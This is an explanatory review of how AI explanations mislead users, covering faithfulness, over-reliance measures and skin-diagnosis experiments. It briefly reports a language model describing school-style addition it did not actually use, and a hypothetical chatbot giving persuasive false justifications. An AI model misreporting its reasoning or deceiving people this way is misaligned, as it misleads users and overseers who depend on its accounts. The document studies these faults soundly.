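# Tracking AI explanations that mislead users and contribute to wrong decisions

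## What AI explanations are and how they can mislead

An AI explanation is anything an AI system shows its user as the reason for an answer or an action. The answer is whatever the system recommends, predicts or states, such as "this mole is benign" or "30 cm". Research papers often call it "advice" or a "recommendation". The explanation may be a sentence, a coloured image, a list of numbers or several pages of working. Distinguishing the two is useful because many systems give answers with no explanation, and users can accept an answer without reading its explanation.

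The research field that produces explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date its formal start to a 2016 programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme funded ways of explaining "black-box" models, whose inner workings are too complex for people to follow. Most of these methods use a second, simpler procedure after the model has given its answer to estimate what influenced that answer. Afroogh and colleagues point out that if the simpler procedure matched the model exactly, people could read the model directly and would need no explanation. Every such explanation therefore has to differ from the model somewhere, and users usually can't tell where. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, provide another kind of explanation by writing out reasons for their own answers, in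 the same fluent prose as the answers.

### The main kinds of explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the model's answer. In a skin-diagnosis tool, one edge of a photographed mole might be coloured red. Feature scores do the same for tables of data. A tool that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking history and blood pressure might show that smoking added 12 points to a patient's risk score. Tools that read text often highlight the words that counted. All of these explanations show what counted, but not why. A doctor who sees a red edge has to come up with the reason herself, such as that the edge is ragged, and her reason may be better than the model's.

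Some tools show similar past cases instead. The skin tool might show the new photograph next to five old ones that the model rates as similar, four of which turned out to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A written rationale gives the reason in a sentence or two: "The border is irregular and the colour is uneven, which suggests melanoma." Xuhai Xu and colleagues used heat maps, similar images and written rationales in a skin-diagnosis study in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, another version of the tool showed only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. A confidence figure on its own is best treated as part of the answer, since "87% likely to be melanoma" doesn't tell the doctor why.

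A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the square of the third side is 25 + 144 = 169, so the side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Unlike a heat map drawn afterwards, text written before the answer can help produce it, and splitting a problem into steps often improves a model's results. But this doesn't show that the written steps determined the answer.

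Assistants that act for their users also report what they did. A coding assistant might finish a job with "I fixed the date bug and ran all the tests, and they passed." The user probably didn't watch, but a log of the commands can confirm or refute the claim. There is no such log for checking a model's account of how it worked something out. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues, who looked inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model reached its answer partly through something like a lookup table for sums of similar numbers. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as taught in school.

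### Three faults that are easy to confuse

An explanation can make a wrong answer sound right, give false reasons for a correct answer, or misreport what produced the answer. These are separate faults, as a hypothetical example shows. Three patients, Anna, Ben and Carla, all have melanoma, and a tool looks at photographs of their moles and writes a sentence of reasons for each answer.

The model tells Anna that the mole is "benign" because "the mole is symmetrical and has a single colour". The mole does have both features, and the model did base its answer on them, but some melanomas look like that too. Although the explanation is accurate, it makes a wrong answer more convincing.

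The model correctly classifies Ben's mole as melanoma and gives the explanation "the border is ragged". But the border is smooth. The model treated a hair lying across it in the photograph as a notch. The explanation accurately describes what led to the model's answer, but it is false about the mole.

Carla's answer is also "melanoma", because "the border is ragged and there are several colours". Both reasons are true, and a dermatologist would accept them, but the model used neither. It responded to a ruler at the edge of the picture. Many of the melanoma photographs it was trained on included rulers, because doctors tend to place rulers beside moles that already worry them.

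Researchers describe Carla's explanation as plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. An explanation can have either quality without the other. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion through different reasoning.

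Researchers disagree about how much an explanation must include to count as faithful. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the factors that causally mattered and to describe correctly how they worked together, though it needn't cover every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written explanations are compressed by nature, so one that omits a factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. If the border had counted a little and the ruler a lot in Carla's case, the two sides might well disagree about whether her explanation was faithful.

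Researchers also commonly confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought by what each claimed about it. In 217 of them, central claims depended on the chain of thought being a true account of a model's computation, though this count is only as accurate as the sorting.

Each fault takes different work to find. Only a biopsy will show that Anna's answer is wrong. A biopsy result is an example of an outcome label, a later finding that settles what the correct decision was. A doctor who looks closely at Ben's photograph can see that the border is smooth, but she may then reject a correct answer because the reason given for it was bad. Neither a biopsy nor a close look reveals the fault in Carla's case, so someone has to test the model itself, for example by cropping out the ruler to see whether the answer changes.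 The fault doesn't harm Carla, but it could harm the next patient whose melanoma a doctor photographs without a ruler.

### Reliance and misled decisions

Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. A doctor who distrusts an AI tool but accepts its wrong answer because her waiting room is full has still over-relied. The paper traces the two concepts to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Some researchers also count it as over-reliance when someone gives an AI system a task it shouldn't have. Accepting a wrong answer is easier to count, provided somebody can establish that the answer was wrong,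 which is often possible for a diagnosis but probably not for advice on whether to leave a job.

A user who never under-relies on a tool can still over-rely on it heavily. If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a doctor accepts everything it suggests, she does well overall and never rejects a correct answer, but she also accepts all five wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for users who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones and act on the difference.

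Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system and neglect evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful information-seeking. Automation bias can cause errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, or errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the system gave no warning. If the skin tool doesn't flag a mole and the doctor never examines it, that is an error of omission, and there is usually no explanation that could have caused it. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove automation bias, because the doctor may have weighed everything carefully and still been wrong.

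A misled decision is a wrong decision that the user would not have made if the AI had given the same answer without an explanation. Over-reliance often involves no misled decision, since people also accept wrong answers that come without explanations. An explanation can also mislead a user into relying on the AI too little. For example, Ben's doctor might have accepted the correct answer, "melanoma", without an explanation, but she rejects it because the explanation describes a ragged border and she sees a smooth one.

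This definition is hard to apply because the record of a decision doesn't show whether the explanation misled the user. Suppose Anna's doctor sends her home, and a biopsy a year later finds melanoma. The hospital has the photograph, the AI's answer and explanation, the doctor's decision and the biopsy result. The doctor may have thought the mole was benign before she opened the tool. She may have had doubts and dropped them when she saw the word "benign", without reading the explanation. Or the answer alone may not have convinced her, and she dropped her doubts when she read that the mole was symmetrical and had a single colour. The explanation misled her only in the third case, but the record would be the same in all three.

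It would help to know what Anna's doctor thought before she saw the tool's output. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, warns that automation bias may tempt clinicians to reverse a correct decision they have already made. If the hospital had recorded a first judgement of "suspicious" and a final one of "benign", it would have evidence of a harmful switch, a change from right to wrong after seeing the AI's output. But the output included both an answer and an explanation, and the answer alone might have changed her mind. Asking her wouldn't settle this, because she would have to guess what she would have decided without the explanation. Researchers can estimate the explanation's effect on groups of users with a withholding trial, which always shows the answer but hides the explanation in some cases at random. They can't use the trial to determine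 whether the explanation changed this doctor's decision that day.

### Two expectations about explanations

People want AI explanations largely because they expect reasons to let users catch errors. A doctor who sees only "melanoma" would have to make the diagnosis herself to check it. A reason is a claim about the case that users can check, often more quickly than they could redo the work. Looking at Ben's border takes seconds. Anyone who reads the triangle calculation can confirm that 25 + 144 = 169, and a heat map that highlighted Carla's ruler would reveal the problem immediately.

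US law relies on a similar idea. Under a 2016 act, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that its makers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out how developers can meet the conditions. For the review condition, it recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, along with relevant information about the patient, including any missing data. This is much more than a one-sentence explanation. FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because it considers clinicians unlikely to have time for the review. The argument therefore depends on users having the time and knowledge to check,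 and on the error being detectable from the explanation, which it was not in Anna's case.

The rival expectation is that people find reasons persuasive whether or not the answer is right. The model that gave a wrong answer often also writes the reasons for it, and whatever caused the error can shape the reasons to match. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) argues from earlier psychology that people tend to accept a justification, even a spurious one, if it seems authoritative or coherent. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by citing two industrial processes, lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating substances). Manufacturers do use both, so a reader who looks them up will find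 that part confirmed. The chatbot also claims that these processes emit significant amounts of greenhouse gas, which is false, but few readers could judge that.

Checking also takes effort. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, and may accept a model's output when a task demands more than they can give. On this view, Anna's doctor would keep her doubts if the model only answered "benign", but would lose them if it added a sensible-sounding sentence about symmetry.

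Explanations may help users catch errors or simply persuade them to accept the answer, depending on the user and the kind of explanation. The two effects differ when the answer is wrong. If explanations help users catch errors, adding one should lower the share of wrong answers that users accept, without making them reject more of the right ones. If explanations simply persuade, adding one should make users accept more answers, whether right or wrong. When a tool is usually right, users who accept more of its answers will often make better decisions on average, so a rise in average accuracy isn't enough to tell which effect occurred.

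## Counting the decisions in which users were misled

To find out whether explanations help users catch errors or simply persuade them, researchers need to know whether the user's first judgement, the AI's answer, and the user's final decision were each right. In the usual experiment, the user decides alone, sees the AI's output, and then keeps or changes the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how AI studies adopted this procedure from psychologists, who had used it to study advice between people.

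*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating next to their own and could change theirs. The researchers made the AI wrong in 5 of the 24 cases. They counted a rating as right if it was 61 or more for a malignant lesion, or 40 or less for a benign one, so a rating between 40 and 61 always counted as wrong.

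Three facts that can each be right or wrong give eight combinations. The last column lists how many of the dermatologists' 5,352 decisions fall into each.

| First judgement | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer kept | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared right answer dropped | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right judgement kept | 487 |
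| Right | Wrong | Wrong | **Harmful switch** | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong judgement kept | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error corrected | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error kept | 543 |

After seeing the AI's rating, the dermatologists corrected 142 wrong judgements and changed 88 correct ones to wrong ones. The net gain of 54 correct decisions raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, from 64% to 65%. The same gain could have come from 54 corrections and no new errors.

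The 82 harmful switches are the clearest sign that the AI's output did damage. But the study describes no explanation shown with the ratings, so the answers presumably caused the damage.

### Four rates from one table

The over-reliance rate covers every case in which the AI was wrong, whatever the user thought at first:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong AI answers that users accepted}}{\text{all wrong AI answers}}$$

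For the dermatologists this is (82 + 543) / 1,115, or 56%, if every wrong final decision counts as accepting the AI's answer.

The other three rates use only the cases in which the user and the AI disagreed at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for the simplest of them, the switch ratio, under the name "switch fraction":

$$\text{switch ratio} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{decisions with initial disagreement}}$$

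The dermatologists switched in 221 of 1,953 such cases, or 11%. This measures how often the AI changed people's minds, but some of those changes were improvements and others were mistakes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{helpful switches}}{\text{helpful switches} + \text{wrong judgements kept}}$$

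$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right judgements kept}}{\text{right judgements kept} + \text{harmful switches}}$$

RAIR is the share of users' initial wrong answers that they corrected when the AI was right. RSR is the share of their initial right answers that they kept when the AI was wrong, so 1 − RSR is the rate of harmful switches. A user who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a user who always ignores it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Only a user who can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones scores 1 on both.

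The dermatologists' RAIR was 139 / 1,384, or 10.0%, and their RSR was 487 / 569, or 85.6%. Küper and colleagues correctly read this as high self-reliance and low AI reliance. But the dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 14.4% of the disagreements in which they were right, and in only 10.0% of those in which they were wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, divides the second percentage by the first to get an "appropriate reliance ratio". The dermatologists' ratio is about 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that users switched to wrong answers at a higher rate than to right ones.

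The scoring may account for some of this. A dermatologist's move from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion counts as a harmful switch, although she still leaned towards "malignant", while a much larger move from 30 to 55 doesn't count as a helpful one. Küper and colleagues also calculated the "weight of advice", the distance a user moves divided by the distance between her first rating and the AI's. On that measure, the dermatologists relied slightly more on the AI when it was right. The ratio of helpful to harmful switching rates has another problem. It would be 2 both for users who make helpful switches in 10% of cases and harmful ones in 5%, and for users who make them in 80% and 40%, although the second group makes eight times as many harmful switches per opportunity.

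### When nobody records the first judgement

If the first judgement isn't recorded, the eight rows reduce to four, and the 82 harmful switches and 543 shared errors are counted together as 625 accepted wrong answers. A hospital with only those figures would know that its dermatologists had accepted 56% of the AI's errors, but not that in 87% of those cases the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the AI's answer.

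Schemmer and colleagues consider it ethically important to distinguish a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI from one who would have missed the diagnosis anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues criticize studies of language models that miss this distinction by treating agreement with the output as reliance.

RAIR and RSR also leave out the four rows in which the user and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these because, if all three judgements match, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on herself. That's reasonable for measuring reliance, but explanations can mislead people in these cases too. A doctor who leans towards "benign" but would have taken a second look might not take it after reading that the mole is symmetrical. RSR would not count this as a misled decision. Explanations could have prevented few corrections among the dermatologists,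 who corrected only 3 of 546 shared errors even without explanations. Doctors who have a patient in the room and the option of a biopsy may well reconsider more often.

Asking people for a first judgement can also change how they use the AI's answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who predicted before seeing the AI's answer followed it at a rate closer to the best possible one than participants who saw it immediately. So a two-step experiment may overstate how well people use a tool that shows its answer immediately. Most of the evidence comes from such experiments. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used two or more steps, and only 4 showed the AI's answer from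 the beginning (some used both designs).

### How a rise in accuracy can hide harm

In this invented example, users choose between two options with an AI's help. They make 1,000 decisions without explanations and 1,000 with them, and the AI is wrong in 200 of each.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 200) | 80 | 100 |
| Right answers accepted (of 800) | 640 | 680 |
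| Right final decisions (of 1,000) | 760 | 780 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 15% |

With only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one. Without explanations, users make 120 right decisions by rejecting the AI's answer and 640 by accepting it, for a total of 760. With explanations, the total is 100 + 680 = 780. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked, even though the share of the AI's errors that users accepted rose from two-fifths to half.

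Whether accuracy rises in a case like this depends on how often the AI is wrong. Explanations raised the acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 10. If the AI is wrong in a share *w* of cases and users behave in the same way, accuracy changes by

$$5(1-w) - 10w = 5 - 15w \text{ percentage points}$$

At *w* = 0.2, this is the 2-point gain in the table. At *w* = 1/3 it is zero, and if the AI is wrong more often than that, the same explanations lower accuracy. Explanations that raise accuracy when a tool is tested on easy cases could therefore lower it when the tool is used on hard ones, even if neither the explanations nor the users change.

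Calculating the gain this way also treats all errors as equally harmful. The explanations led to 40 fewer rejected right answers and 20 more accepted wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, users were better off without the explanations. This could easily happen in a clinic where most of the AI's errors are missed melanomas and most rejected right answers lead only to an unnecessary biopsy.

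The example doesn't include users' first judgements, so it can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR. It would be evidence about the effect of explanations only if the cases that came with one had been chosen at random.

Real experiments have produced milder versions of this pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with two forms of AI advice, a single combined answer and advice broken down into parts. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the single answer and 3.8 with the broken-down advice. But users overrode 40.0% of wrong answers without explanations and 37.7% with them. That drop could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that explanations did harm. But because the override rate didn't rise, the overall gain is not evidence that users got better at catching errors, and the paper warns against interpreting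 it that way.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews they saw. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted towards the AI's answer. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, while RSR was 71.9% without and 69.5% with them. Because the fall in RSR was not statistically significant, they conclude that users hadn't simply become more willing to follow the AI. This seems too confident, because the reported test result implies a margin of error of almost 8 points either way. The true change in RSR could be anything from a fall of 10 points, which would cancel out the gain in RAIR, to a rise of 5.

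In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the two rates moved in opposite directions. Explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only scored features, and a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The estimates are very imprecise (the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%), but both differences suggest that users who see examples follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. The RAIR results alone would have favoured adding examples.

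### One word for several measurements

Two figures for "over-reliance" can't be compared until it is clear which cases each one counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* sorts its 22 studies into three groups by how they name the rows of the three-way table. Ten use what the review calls the traditional view, which counts every wrong final decision after a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, including the shared errors. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who count only harmful switches as over-reliance. The remaining two use a scheme from Cabitza and colleagues that calls a harmful switch "detrimental over-reliance" and a helpful switch "beneficial over-reliance", so people can over-rely even on a right answer.

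The review isn't consistent either. Its appendix defines over-reliance as harmful switches divided by all initial disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong in them. The dermatologists' decisions give very different results under the three formulas:

| Formula for "over-reliance" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final decisions, out of all wrong AI answers | 625 / 1,115 | 56.1% |
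| Harmful switches, out of cases where the user was right and the AI wrong | 82 / 569 | 14.4% |
| Harmful switches, out of all initial disagreements | 82 / 1,953 | 4.2% |

Under the third formula, "over-reliance" falls if the AI is right more often in the cases where users disagree with it, because the denominator grows. This happens even if users are just as likely as before to adopt a wrong answer. The first two formulas don't have this problem, because they count only cases in which the AI was wrong.

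Many studies don't report any of these. Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, with 16 studies, followed by some form of over-reliance with 13, RAIR with 10, RSR with 9 and under-reliance with 8. A study that publishes the eight counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they want, as Küper and colleagues did. This would clear up most of the confusion and require only one small table.

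Counting also gets harder when there are more than two options. A user can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and choose a different wrong one, so a wrong final decision no longer proves that she accepted the AI's answer. When the answer is a number, an incorrect AI estimate can still be closer to the truth than the user's own, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* treats switching to such an estimate as good reliance. For its multiple-choice law-school questions, however, it treats all wrong options as equally wrong.

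### Reasonable bets that turn out badly

All of these rates judge reliance by how the case turned out, which can be unfair to users. Suppose a doctor knows that an AI is right in 95% of cases like the one in front of her, and that she is right in 70%. She follows the AI, and it is wrong. The table counts this as over-reliance, even though following the AI was the better bet. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with distinguishing "outcome-graded" reliance, judged by whether the AI was right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, judged by whether following it was the better bet.

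Guo and colleagues turned the second idea into a measure. They define a user's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI's answer when it differs from her own, which is the switch ratio. They then compare her with an ideal user who sees the same information, knows how often the user and the AI are each right given that information, and always picks the answer with the better expected result. A user over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal user's, so accepting some wrong answers doesn't by itself count as over-reliance.

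In a made-up example, a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 photographs, each with two possible diagnoses. The AI is right about 40 of the 50 sharp photographs and 20 of the 50 blurred ones. The ideal user follows the AI on the sharp photographs and the doctor on the blurred ones, and gets 40 + 30 = 70 right. She still accepts ten wrong answers from the AI, because nothing she can see distinguishes them from the 40 right ones.

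The real doctor follows the AI on 35 sharp photographs and 25 blurred ones, and can expect to get 56 right. She follows it 60 times, compared with the ideal user's 50. If she had chosen her 60 cases perfectly, by taking all the sharp photographs and only 10 blurred ones, she could have expected 68. So of the 14 right decisions she loses, only 2 come from following the AI too often, and 12 come from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss:

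$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

*R* is the ideal user's score (70), *R*<sup>m</sup> is the best score possible at the real user's reliance level (68), and *B* is the real user's score (56). *R*<sub>∅</sub> is the score from always following whichever side is better on average, here the AI (60). The two losses are 0.2 and 1.2. Their sum is more than 1, so the doctor would have scored higher by always following the AI.

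The distinction affects what a developer should fix. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations helped people answer law-school admission questions when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. They suggested that explanations brought no overall benefit because people over-relied on the AI. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These users therefore needed help telling which of the AI's answers were likely to be wrong, and warning them to trust it less would have gained almost nothing.

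The size of that result warrants some caution. The main analysis assumes an ideal user who knows how the cases in the data turned out. Real users couldn't have known this, so the analysis exaggerates how much better they could have done. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with a more cautious benchmark and report that their conclusions held.

The measure deals with the unfairness, but it doesn't count misled decisions. It describes how well people relied on the AI over a whole set of cases, and it doesn't show which of the accepted errors an explanation caused. It also depends on how much each outcome counts. If every right decision in the invented example counts the same, users did better with explanations, even though they accepted 20 more errors. If a missed melanoma counts three times as much as an unnecessary biopsy, they could have done worse.

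The objection also has less force when researchers compare users who see explanations with users who don't. If following the AI was a reasonable bet, it was reasonable with or without an explanation. In Guo and colleagues' framework, an explanation gives the ideal user no information that she couldn't get from the case and the AI's answer, so it wouldn't change her decision. If real users accept more wrong answers when they see explanations, the fact that the bet was reasonable doesn't account for the increase.

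### Whether reliance is the right thing to count

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that research on clinical AI tools has focused on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and so misses much of what matters in a hospital. They draw partly on their own earlier studies, which used the same measures.

They complain that clinicians often don't accept or reject an answer as a whole. A doctor may follow one part of a treatment recommendation and ignore another, depending on how urgent the case is, and the three-way table has no row for partial acceptance. They also complain that the sequence of events in an experiment may not match practice on the ward, where a tool might send an alert at the bedside or give its advice only after the doctor has placed an order.

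Their most serious objection to counting misled decisions is that the AI's task is usually only part of the clinician's. Studies of how wrong AI diagnoses "mislead" doctors tend to record the doctor's diagnosis but not what she does next. A doctor might accept a wrong answer of "benign" and still ask the patient to come back in six weeks, or a wrong answer might prompt a useful test. The table would then record a harmful switch even though the patient came to no harm. The table can also miss harm, for instance when a doctor keeps her correct diagnosis but, reassured by the AI's reasons, puts the patient on a slower waiting list.

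They also argue that explanations can be valuable beyond the decision itself, such as for justifying a choice to colleagues or talking to a patient. This is probably true, but it is a weak reason not to count errors, because an explanation that helps a doctor present a diagnosis to a patient also helps when the diagnosis is wrong.

Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures but make them more realistic. They suggest, for example, that radiologists write out their diagnosis as they would for a real patient instead of clicking to accept the AI's. For the three-way table, this mostly affects what goes into the last column. If researchers record what the doctor did for the patient (a biopsy, a follow-up appointment or a discharge) as well as the label she chose, they can still count switches and also see which ones mattered. Someone then has to decide whether a six-week follow-up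 for a melanoma was the right decision, and two dermatologists might disagree.

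## How often explained wrong answers are accepted

Several experiments have compared how people respond to wrong AI answers with and without explanations. Some also measured how people did with no AI.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; preprint of a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) made both comparisons. It reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians, and the two groups responded very differently.

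### Lay people judging moles

The lay participants decided whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. Each person judged 12 photographs twice, once with the AI's help and once without. The researchers chose each participant's photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its usual error rate.

Each participant used one of four versions of the tool, assigned at random. The simplest version showed only the prediction and the model's confidence. Each of the others added either a heat map, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can also process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without the AI.

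| Version | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who got a photograph wrong when the AI was wrong had ended up agreeing with the AI. The 21.1-point fall in accuracy with a written explanation therefore means that the share of wrong answers people agreed with rose by 21.1 points. Without an explanation, it rose by 14.6 points, so the answer itself accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The explanation added an estimated 6.5 points, or six to seven extra wrong decisions for every 100 wrong answers from the AI.

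The 6.5 points are a rough estimate because each person saw only two wrong answers and about 156 people used each version, giving at most about 310 decisions per version. After adjusting for age, gender and other differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra fall at 4.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 9.3. The written explanation probably did harm when the AI was wrong, but the harm could have been slight. The heat map's extra 0.7 points are too small a difference to support any conclusion.

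A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the written explanation, since it has the highest average. This is the pattern from the invented example with 1,000 decisions, now with real users. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI was right and removed 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *w* of cases and people behave in the same way, the explanation changes accuracy by

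$$4.8(1-w) - 6.5w = 4.8 - 11.3w \text{ percentage points}$$

The explanation adds more right decisions than wrong ones as long as the AI is wrong less than about 42% of the time. At the experiment's error rate, it would add about 40 right decisions and 11 wrong ones per 1,000 photographs.

Whether that trade is good depends on which decisions are affected. Across all four versions, the AI raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points and overall accuracy by 6.1. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point. The AI mostly stopped people from mistaking harmless moles for cancer, which spares them worry and perhaps a clinic visit, but it hardly helped them find melanomas.

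Three dermatologists scored each written explanation for correctness and for how much it would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its written explanation scored badly, people still did 11.7 points better than with heat maps and 9.2 points better than with similar photographs. They were apparently responding to being given reasons in sentences. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published study, Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

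When the AI was wrong, the written explanations were more likely to apply a real diagnostic criterion to something ambiguous than to describe features that weren't in the photograph, which happened rarely. In one case, the AI classified a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole that looks unusual, as melanoma. The explanation stated that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A dermatologist might find that a weak reason, since dysplastic moles are often uneven, but a lay person looking at the picture would find the statement roughly true. The explanation that Anna's doctor read had the same fault, but the AI's error was in the opposite direction.

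The similar photographs had a different weakness, because the tool retrieved only those with the same diagnosis as its prediction. If it wrongly predicted melanoma, the user saw only melanomas and none of the harmless moles that looked just as similar. An explanation built this way can't show that a case could plausibly have a different diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasons affect what people see, so that someone who reads "irregular border" looks at a blurry edge again and now finds it irregular. They also suggest that people have to interpret a heat map themselves, whereas a sentence gives them an interpretation. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so part of the effect could come from the tone rather than the reasons. A version with the same reasons in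 hesitant language would have helped to separate the two.

The explanations also affected people's confidence. Ideally, people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened this link between confidence and accuracy among lay people. This matters outside an experiment because a person who is unsure about a mole can still show it to a doctor. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes the resulting problem for clinics. A patient arrives convinced of a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor has to both find the right one and persuade the patient to give up the wrong one.

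### Physicians and a harder task

The physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a type of lymphoma, and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was wrong in about 2.5 of the 12 cases on average. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised that by about 21 percentage points overall.

The tool's wrong answers had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever version they used. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and resisted the AI's errors.

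The accuracy figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen as much as the lay people's. Accuracy also misses some of the wrong answers that physicians accepted. Suppose the patient has Lyme disease, the physician first types "eczema", the AI suggests pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash), and the physician switches to that. Her accuracy hasn't changed, because both diagnoses are wrong, but she has accepted the AI's wrong answer. With hundreds of possible diagnoses and a low starting accuracy, this could happen often. To show that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, the researchers would have to count how often the physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis.

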